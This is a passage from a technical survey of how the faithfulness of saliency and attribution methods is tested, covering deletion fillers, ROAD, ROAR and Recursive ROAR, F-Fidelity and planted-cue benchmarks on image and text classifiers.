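For a linear model, integrated gradients with baseline x′ scores each pixel by how much the output drops when that pixel is replaced with its value in x′. Suppose pixel A has value 1 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.6 and weight 2. Filling with black (0) lowers the output by 1 for A and 1.2 for B, while filling with grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Integrated gradients with a black baseline therefore ranks B first, which is the best order when the test fills with black but the wrong one when it fills with grey.

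Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The average change is then wᵢ/2, which depends only on the weight, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order. But such noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the reverse of that order gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, because the best order is still different from the best order when pixels are replaced with black.

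With deep networks, the choice of filler can reverse the results. Blücher and colleagues ran 40 versions of the deletion test, combining five fillers, four numbers of superpixels and the two ResNet-50 networks. These versions produced 17 different rankings of the saliency methods when the most relevant superpixels were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. In one comparison of three methods with the most relevant removed first, integrated gradients came first when pieces of other photographs filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model filled them. With the least relevant removed first, it came last with the photographs and first with the diffusion model. Researchers could therefore look for a version of the test that favours the method they prefer.

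The versions disagree partly because they differ in how far a map can improve on random removal. Suppose that removing superpixels at random cuts the average class probability to 0.2. A perfect map can lower it by at most another 0.2 when the top superpixels are removed first, but can raise it by up to 0.8 when the bottom ones are removed first. A gentler filler increases the possible improvement in the first test and reduces it in the second. The area between the two curves has a maximum of 1 for every filler, and ranking by this area reduced the 40 versions to 7 rankings, which differed mainly in how they ordered the weaker methods.

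Picard and colleagues repeated this with 10 fillers and 12 saliency methods and found that the ranking still depended heavily on the filler. They suspect the earlier study lacked fillers that remove a lot of information. The area between the curves seems to cancel the filler's average severity, but not its tendency to suit some maps more than others.

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a method gains from using the same filler as the test. They computed Shapley values with four different fillers and tested each version with all four. Measured by the area between the curves, the matching version scored highest in three of the four tests and trailed by 0.0015 in the other. In the test with simple inpainting, the matching version scored 0.47, the worst mismatched version 0.40, and relevance propagation, the best method of any other kind, 0.35. Shapley values therefore won this test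 with any of the four fillers, but a gap of 0.07 could easily change the ranking of methods with closer scores.

On text, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of their sign test over three fillers (deletion, mask tokens and switching off attention). Averaging makes it harder for a method to score well only because it suits one filler, but it doesn't help if all three differ from what the model was trained on.

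### Training the model to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues include texts with missing tokens in training, so that the inputs used in testing resemble the training data. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On texts with missing tokens, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fillers.

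The scores of saliency methods also changed. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues see such changes as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had strongly affected the earlier scores. Another likely cause is that training a model to predict the label from a few words should make it depend less on any one word, which may lower its true comprehensiveness.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) extend this to any number of missing tokens. They mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa's average accuracy on intact text did not fall, but training took about twice as many passes through the data.

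They then checked whether the models handle masked text as familiar input. When every token is masked, the input shows only the text's length, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, but the new models did not.

A second check tests statistically for distribution shift. Madsen and colleagues record how the model's internal activations are distributed over randomly masked validation texts. They then mask test texts in the order given by a saliency map, calculate how unusual the resulting activations are, and combine the results into one p-value, where a value below 0.05 signals a shift. The check is needed because a saliency map removes tokens selectively, while the model was trained only on random masking. The masked texts almost always passed after the new training but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning.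 A pass means only that the check found no shift, but earlier studies had not run such a check.

On these models, methods that mask tokens scored highest. On SST-2, masking one token at a time scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for the L2 norm of the gradient. A random order scores 0. Madsen and colleagues attribute this result to the models' new ability to handle masks. But the highest-scoring method also uses the same filler as the test, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

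Training with gaps should be easy to apply to images too, and the more robust of Blücher and colleagues' two networks suggests that ordinary image augmentation already provides part of the benefit. For both images and text, the results apply only to the model trained with gaps. A developer with a finished classifier would have to replace it, but only once, whereas retraining after removal requires a new model for every saliency method.

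### Filling the gap with likely content

Other remedies leave the model unchanged and aim to make the altered input look normal. ROAD, a test by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise.

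Blending the gaps into the image also hides their shape. If a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a black hole where the object was still reveals the answer. This problem is most serious when a researcher trains a new model on the altered images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed pixels, with no image content. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

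The ROAD paper ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With one fixed filler colour and no retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. With ROAD, which makes the gaps blend in, it was 0.58. Retraining also made little difference with ROAD, as the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, against 3,903 seconds for the usual test with retraining. The eight methods were all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the agreement might be lower for a more varied set.

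*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. On CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89. But in the text "The movie is great. I liked it", averaging the embeddings around "great" would mix "is" with a full stop.

Kim and colleagues adapt a different idea from image research, which is to average over plausible replacements. For text, BERT can supply them. If x₋ᵢ is the text without token i, their method, input marginalisation, computes the probability of class y as

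p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(y | x₋ᵢ, w) · p(w | x₋ᵢ)

where w runs over the words that could fill the gap and p(w | x₋ᵢ) is BERT's estimate of how likely each one is. The token's score is the fall in the log odds of the class. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they skip those with a likelihood below 0.00001.

On SST-2, words that annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation, compared with 0.175 when a padding token filled the gap. Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test that replaced up to 20 per cent of the tokens with words sampled from BERT. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token. The lead is modest, and the test again used the same filler as input marginalisation.

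Replacing a removed pixel or word with likely content can restore the information that was removed. Suppose the word "great" is removed from "The movie is great. I really liked it." and BERT's guesses for the missing word are "great" (50 per cent), "good" (30 per cent) and "bad" (20 per cent). If the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40 for these three versions, the weighted average is 0.85. The probability falls only from 0.97 to 0.85, even if the classifier relies on "great" more than on any other word, because four fifths of the substitutes are also positive words.

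Picard and colleagues describe the same problem in images. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when those pixels are removed, an inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, and the classifier's husky score stays high. If an unfaithful map marks the dog instead, the inpainting model paints snow there too, which adds to the evidence for a husky. They also show two very different maps, one of them random, which led to nearly identical reconstructions and so to the same deletion score. ROAD adds less new detail than an image generator, but a classifier may still treat a smooth white patch in a snowfield as snow.

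It is less clear how often inpainting restores what was removed. Vision transformers allow a comparison without filler because they can leave out patches, much as a text model can ignore a token. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting and leaving out patches had very similar effects on such a model's output and internal activations. This suggests that inpainting restores little on average when the gaps are random. The husky case is different because the map selects exactly the region that is easy to predict from its surroundings.

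When too little context remains, filling in likely words has the opposite fault. In the accuracy comparison by Hase and colleagues, averaging over BERT's guesses was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best filler. They take this as a sign of a larger distribution shift. Another explanation seems at least as plausible: when most of a review is missing, BERT may fill in a wrong word such as "bad", which adds evidence for the wrong class. A mask token is less natural but doesn't add such evidence.

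Replacing a word or patch with likely content, unlike replacing it with a neutral filler, therefore measures what it adds to the information in its surroundings. This is useful to know, but it underrates any part that the model relies on and the surroundings make predictable, so it is a poor test of faithfulness on its own.

### Rewriting the text to change the prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid restoring the removed evidence by filling the gaps with text that supports a different label. They trained a second language model, the "editor", to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. In the test, they mask the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest saliency scores, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask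 another 10 per cent, up to half the text. A saliency map is better if fewer tokens have to be masked before the prediction changes.

They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They had fine-tuned one on the task, and the other was the standard instruction-tuned version, which follows written requests. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 per cent of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution texts on SST-2, as a range over three saliency methods.

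| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest editor | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Largest editor | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Switching off attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

Most masked texts were highly improbable under the instruction-tuned model, so Hase and colleagues' advice for BERT, to use mask tokens or switch off attention, does not apply to this kind of model. BERT was trained to fill in masked tokens before it was fine-tuned, while Gemma was trained to predict the next token. The low figures for the fine-tuned version are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to recognise normal language, so the figures may be low because the model no longer detects the damage. Still, all the replacement methods produced similar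 rankings of the saliency methods on that version, which suggests that the choice of replacement did little harm there. On the instruction-tuned version, only the editors produced rankings similar to one another.

With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, the L1 norm of the gradient needed 33.5 per cent of the tokens on SST-2, compared with 44.6 per cent for a random order and 45.7 per cent for integrated gradients. Its lead over random order was smaller on the instruction-tuned model, where it needed 41.4 per cent and random order needed 44.8 per cent. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, no method consistently beat random order for the instruction-tuned model.

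An editor can also change a prediction by adding new evidence. If a map for "The movie is great" ranks "The" first, the editor can write "No movie is great", and the prediction may flip even though "The" had no influence on the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. An image version would have the same problem, because a generator allowed to paint a dog into any large enough gap could change the prediction wherever the gap is.

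## Retraining the model after removal

A classifier trained on intact images may respond erratically to gaps, and no filler fully prevents this. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids the problem by training a new classifier on images that already contain the gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, run the test as follows:

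1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

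If a saliency method finds the informative pixels, the new classifier has little left to learn from and its accuracy falls sharply.

### Results on images

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels by training ResNet-50 networks on photographs from ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). For each scoring method, they removed the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in some versions of a dataset and kept only those pixels in others. This made 180 altered versions of each dataset and 540 in total. They trained five networks on every version, 2,700 in all.

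Networks retrained on ImageNet images with 90 per cent of the pixels replaced at random still reached an accuracy of 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent on intact images. Without retraining, the same replacement cut accuracy to 0.5 per cent. Most of that drop therefore came from testing the networks on a kind of image they had not been trained on, rather than from lost information.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after removing the top 90 per cent and retraining. Lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method.

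| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

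The three basic methods did worse than random here. At lower percentages they did no better than random, with a few exceptions. For example, guided backpropagation had a small lead on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, used here with 15 noisy copies of each image, didn't help, but two variants of it did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance across the copies. The two give the same value wherever the average score is zero, because the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean.

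The signs of the scores may explain how a method could do worse than random. The basic methods ranked pixels by signed score, so removing the top 90 per cent left the pixels with the most negative scores, which may matter to the model as much as the most positive ones. The results for Birdsnap fit this explanation. With the gradient, accuracy was 57.51 per cent when only the highest-scored tenth of the pixels remained and 56.08 per cent when only the lowest-scored tenth remained, compared with about 38 per cent for a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of a single map, so that pixels were ranked by absolute value, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

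Squaring alone does not explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. A network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR probably gives compact maps better scores whether or not they are more faithful. The lead also disappeared when the test kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, in which case a good method should preserve accuracy. With a tenth of each ImageNet image left, accuracy was 63.25 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared and 63.60 per cent for random pixels.

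### Redundant evidence

Retraining makes redundancy a more serious problem, because the new model can learn to use whatever evidence remains. Suppose a classifier relies on "great" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", and a saliency map correctly ranks "great" first. After a researcher masks the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, the new classifier can learn to rely on "liked" instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map looks no better than a random one.

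Much of the redundancy in images is between neighbouring pixels, while in text it is often between words far apart, such as "great" in one sentence and "liked" in the next. Distant parts of an image can also be redundant, since a dog's ears and its muzzle can each be enough to identify the class.

Hooker and colleagues knew that accuracy might not fall until all of a set of redundant features were gone, so they measured it at several percentages of removal to catch any sudden drop. They also mention recomputing the scores after every retraining, but they didn't do this because their experiment was too large and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks.

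Madsen and colleagues adopted this idea for text in 2021 and named the test Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10 per cent of the tokens in each text and train a new model. They then compute new saliency maps from that model, mask another 10 per cent, and repeat the process until every token is masked. In the example, the second model relies on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" first and the next round masks it.

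On Diabetes, a set of long, repetitive hospital records, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version, which recomputes the scores between rounds. Even masking 10 per cent of the tokens per round can be too much, because one round may mask many tokens before the scores are recomputed. With RoBERTa and integrated gradients, masking about 51 tokens of each Diabetes record at once lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, to about 65 per cent. Masking ten tokens one at a time, with retraining after each, lowered it to about 55 per cent.

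### Recursive ROAR's score and results

The summary score is the relative area between curves, RACU. Let bᵢ be the model's performance after random masking at step i, pᵢ its performance after masking by saliency score, b_end its performance with everything masked, and Δxᵢ the extra share of tokens masked between steps i and i + 1. Then

RACU = Σᵢ ½Δxᵢ[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σᵢ ½Δxᵢ[(bᵢ − b_end) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_end)]

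The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve. The denominator is what that area would be if the method's first removals cut performance straight to the fully masked level. Suppose performance at 0, 50 and 100 per cent masking is 90, 80 and 50 for random masking, and 90, 60 and 50 for a saliency method. The areas are 10 and 25, so RACU is 40 per cent. A random ranking scores 0, and a negative score means the method did worse than random.

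Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on an LSTM with an attention layer and three of them on RoBERTa, with five training runs each. The datasets were film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes), the sentence pairs of SNLI, and three sets of artificial reading-comprehension questions (bAbI). These are the RACU scores in per cent:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
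|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
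| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method scored highest in every test. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored highest on the film reviews and SNLI, and the plain gradient scored highest on the other five datasets. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and these results rarely justify the extra computation.

The most striking contrast is on SNLI, where integrated gradients scored −13.9 with the LSTM and 56.7 with RoBERTa. Part of this contrast comes from how RACU is scaled. Madsen and colleagues masked only the first sentence of each pair, and the second alone reveals much of the answer. With the first sentence fully masked, the LSTM's performance fell only from 78 to 67 per cent and RoBERTa's from 91 to 71. On a range of 11 points, a RACU of −13.9 means that the LSTM's performance was on average at most about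 1.5 points above the random curve. RoBERTa's was on average up to 11 points below it. The two models did differ, but the failure on the LSTM was small.

On six of the eight datasets, the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order with both models. The exceptions are SNLI and Anemia, where the confidence intervals are wide. The best method therefore seems to depend more on the task than on which of the two models is used.

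### Do the text results contradict the image results?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and say that this contradicts earlier evaluations in computer vision. The conflict is much weaker than this suggests, partly because Hooker and colleagues used only ResNet-50 and so couldn't test whether results depend on the model. All three of their datasets are for classifying photographs, while the text datasets range from film reviews to artificial puzzles. Even across these similar image tasks, the best method varied, with the two successful SmoothGrad variants working best with the gradient on ImageNet and Food 101 but with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

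The more surprising difference is that the methods mostly scored better than random rankings on text, while the basic methods did no better than random on images. Of the 56 scores on text, 53 are above zero, although some are too close to zero to be significant. But the text study discarded the sign of the saliency scores. It took the L2 norm of the gradient, and the later study by Madsen and colleagues lists the experiment's other two gradient-based methods under their absolute-value versions. Discarding the sign raised the basic methods slightly above random on images, so it probably explains part of the difference.

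The recursive procedure may account for more of the difference, because it gives a method further chances to find redundant evidence. This seems at least as necessary for images as for text, since networks can classify photographs well from a random tenth of the pixels. Training also differed, in that the image networks started from random weights every time, while RoBERTa had already been pretrained on text containing mask tokens.

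Only the gradient and integrated gradients appear in both studies, and neither study tested images and text with the same procedure. The results support testing a saliency method on the task and model it will be used for, but they don't show that gradient methods are more faithful on text than on images.

### When the gaps reveal the label

Retraining also allows the new model to learn from the gaps themselves. Rong and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise CIFAR-10 classes from the outlines of removed pixels, call this class information leakage. If x′ is the altered image, C its class and M the mask that records which pixels are missing, then

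I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add to the mask's information about the class, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image.

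If the filler makes every gap visible, the altered image shows the mask, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full towards the retrained model's accuracy. If the gaps blend into the image, the third term largely cancels the second.

The choice of filler for removed pixels changed the ranking of saliency methods. Rong and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 images with the removed pixels filled in one fixed colour, and compared four versions of integrated gradients. The SmoothGrad version came last when the most relevant pixels were removed and first when the least relevant were removed. Its masks also revealed the most about the class. When the filler blended into the image, the SmoothGrad version came first in both tests, followed by plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR experiment may therefore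 be partly due to class information leaking through the masks, and the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may not extend to other datasets and fillers.

In text, both the gaps left by masking and the words that remain can reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it occurs in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word is right 60 per cent of the time. A saliency method may mark "and" as evidence for the positive label but overlook it in negative reviews. If a researcher masks the marked words, "and" remains only in the 40 negative reviews. A new classifier that labels every review with "and" as negative and the rest as positive is right 70 per cent of the time, so removing the word raises accuracy.

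The masking leaks information about the correct label because the maps used to choose what to mask explain that label's score. Explaining the predicted label instead would leak almost as much, since an accurate model mostly predicts the correct label. It would also make the result depend on the model's accuracy, because masking the words behind a wrong prediction can help the model.

If the saliency method ranks "and" as important in the next round, now that the word indicates a negative review, recursive ROAR reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at 60 per cent masking, and leakage may have contributed to integrated gradients' score of −27.9 on that dataset.

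Madsen and colleagues point out that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more, which holds only when the test removes the top-scored parts. When the test keeps those parts, a good method should preserve accuracy, so leakage makes the method look better. Some methods leak more than others, so leakage can also distort comparisons between methods in either version of the test.

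Another way to prevent leakage is to leave no gaps in the image. The planted-pattern test in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* replaces the marked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the same image without the pattern, so the mask's shape gives almost no information about the class.

### A test of a different model

ROAR computes saliency maps for one model and measures the accuracy of another, which is trained on images with the highest-ranked pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But an image can contain information about the label that the original model doesn't use. For example, an outline of the main object, drawn without using any model, might do very well in the test.

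Retraining can also cause the opposite error, making a faithful map appear wrong. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, a faithful map marks the watermark, but a network retrained without it can learn to recognise the horse. Accuracy then hardly changes, even though the map correctly identified what the first network used. Recursive ROAR would continue by explaining the second network, but that would add no information about the first.

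The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrate the difference. Each example has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with 16 features, in which the label depends on whether a variable z is positive. Only the first four features contain z, but all 16 contain the noise η, which is ten times as strong. They removed the 12 features without z first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR, the test with retraining, showed that the ranking was bad.

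However, a linear model fitted to all 16 features should use the 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model would then rely on the 12, and a faithful map would have to give them substantial scores. After the 12 are removed, the retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the remaining four features. ROAR therefore identifies features whose information about the label is hard to replace, while the deletion test without retraining more closely measures which features the original model used.

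Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a saliency method for an architecture, not for one trained model. The test is useful for choosing a method before training a classifier, but less useful for checking the explanation of a deployed model's decision.

### Fine-tuning once instead

ROAR needs a saliency map for every training example and a new model for each combination of saliency method, percentage of the input removed and training run. This is practical for an LSTM or the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa that Madsen and colleagues used. They considered ROAR difficult to apply to large language models because they are hard to fine-tune, and infeasible for saliency methods such as SHAP, whose computation time grows exponentially with input length.

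Newer tests fine-tune a model once on randomly masked inputs and then use it to evaluate every saliency method. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10 per cent of their parts missing. Because the masks are random, the copy can't learn to associate particular gaps with a label. The test then stays within the same 10 per cent limit. From the s highest-scored parts of an input with n parts, it removes a random selection of size

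min(0.5s, 0.1n)

The test measures the loss of accuracy and averages it over 50 selections. In an image of 1,000 pixels, it removes 50 of the top 100 pixels, but only 100 of the top 500.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a saliency map, so they knew the correct order of the resulting maps. They then measured the rank correlation between the noise level and the loss of accuracy when a test removed the top-scored parts. The correct correlation is −1, because noisier maps should cause smaller losses. With Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.81 for a deletion test without retraining and 0.99 for ROAR, which almost exactly reversed the correct order. Zheng and colleagues blame leakage and possible problems in training the new networks.

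The check has limits. Noise also scatters the top pixels, so a test could get the order right by rewarding compact maps. And detecting added noise is easier than deciding between two reasonable saliency methods.

On text, the simple deletion test already ordered the maps almost perfectly, with correlations of −0.94 or better on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the natural robustness of text models. Their figures, which give accuracy without fine-tuning on masked inputs, only partly support that:

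| Model | Dataset | Intact | 10 per cent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.23% | 41.81% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 50.25% | 39.87% |
| LSTM | SST-2 | 82.45% | 79.82% |
| Text transformer | SST-2 | 80.85% | 73.28% |

The LSTM was much more robust than the ResNet, but the two transformers were similarly robust. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent on SST-2 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The text transformer lost about a quarter of its accuracy above that level, and the vision transformer lost about a fifth. Architecture seems to matter at least as much as whether the data are images or text.

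F-Fidelity takes less time to run than ROAR. For two saliency methods on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ROAR took 7,378 seconds and F-Fidelity took 4,026. Each further method would add about 3,700 seconds with ROAR and about 550 with F-Fidelity. These figures are based on one training run per method, whereas Hooker and colleagues trained 25 networks for each method on each dataset when removing pixels.

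F-Fidelity explains one model and tests another, although the fine-tuned copy resembles the original more closely than a retrained model would. The masked fine-tuning that Madsen and colleagues introduced for RoBERTa avoids this mismatch because the same fine-tuned model is explained, tested and used. The method recomputes the importance scores after each removal, as Recursive ROAR does, but on the same model. RACU scores were higher than with retraining, rising from 26.1 to 40.4 for the gradient on SST-2 and from 42.0 to 98.3 for integrated gradients with absolute values on bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues think the absence of leakage is part of the reason. Another likely reason is that a retrained model can keep its accuracy higher by adapting to the particular gaps each method leaves.

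Neither study tested a large language model. Zheng and colleagues tested text transformers with two and four layers. Masked fine-tuning relies on RoBERTa's pretraining with mask tokens, and models trained to predict the next token lack that pretraining. The 2026 studies of language models described earlier, including Nguyen's and *Jacobian Scopes*, leave the model unchanged and remove tokens from the prompt, so the input is again unlike the text the model was trained on.

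Madsen and colleagues suggest adding mask tokens to further pretraining, or telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted. An instruction takes almost no work and lets researchers test the model that people use. But they would still have to check that the model treats the gaps as ordinary input. The statistical check used for RoBERTa requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies with closed models don't provide.

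## Planting a cue whose importance is known

Deletion and retraining tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the original model relied on. Some researchers therefore train a model to rely on a cue they have chosen. For example, they might stamp a watermark on every horse photograph in a training set, train a classifier, confirm that its predictions follow the watermark, and then check whether a saliency method highlights the watermark. This test needs no filler to replace deleted input, and it uses the same model that the saliency method explains. Confirming what the model relies on is the difficult step, because a network that has learned the watermark may still use the horse as well.

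### Objects pasted into scenes

For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination has 1,000 images, so the object gives no information about the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent.

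These figures show that the objects matter far more to one network than to the other, though they don't give the correct score for any pixel. Yang and Kim compared the average score that each saliency method gave the object's pixels in the two networks. Grad-CAM's scores differed the most, while guided backpropagation tended to score the objects similarly in both.

They also added a dog-shaped pattern to images, computed so that the network's outputs stayed almost the same. A faithful map should hardly change, but most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much higher scores in over 80 per cent of the images. Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this error because the dog is highly visible in the input.

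In another experiment, every image of a bamboo forest contained a dog, as did the images in up to nine other scene classes. When the dog appeared in one to six of the ten classes, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it appeared in seven or more, the loss was at most 2 points. But even the network that had seen dogs only in bamboo forests recognised 78 per cent of those scenes without the dog. It used both the dog and the bamboo, and nobody knows how a correct saliency map would divide importance between them.

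### Making the rest of the image uninformative

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by changing the labels. They collected photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and relabelled each photograph by coin toss, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered every image labelled positive with a watermark, a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so one with 95 per cent accuracy must rely on it almost entirely.

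If only positive images carry a watermark, its absence is the evidence for the negative label. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a region F that includes every place where an alteration could have appeared, and measure its share of the total score:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100 per cent in images of both classes. Earlier tests often counted only the cue belonging to the image's own class, and so could reject a correct map.

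They trained 100 networks, 70 per cent of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of the score in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image. None of the methods consistently came close to 100 per cent. As a network's accuracy rose during training, the region's share of the score rose consistently only for SHAP on the watermark.

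In a variant, each image kept its original label with probability r instead of one half, which made the bird informative again. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value of the altered region is at least a fraction 1.5 − r of the total, or at least 70 per cent when r is 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed this pattern only for the watermark, not for the other alterations.

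### The same idea applied to beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifiers reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles.

On text, they tested two kinds of explanation that they had not tested on images. One was the attention weights of a recurrent network. The other was extracted rationales, which are the words a model selects from a review and then uses alone to classify it.

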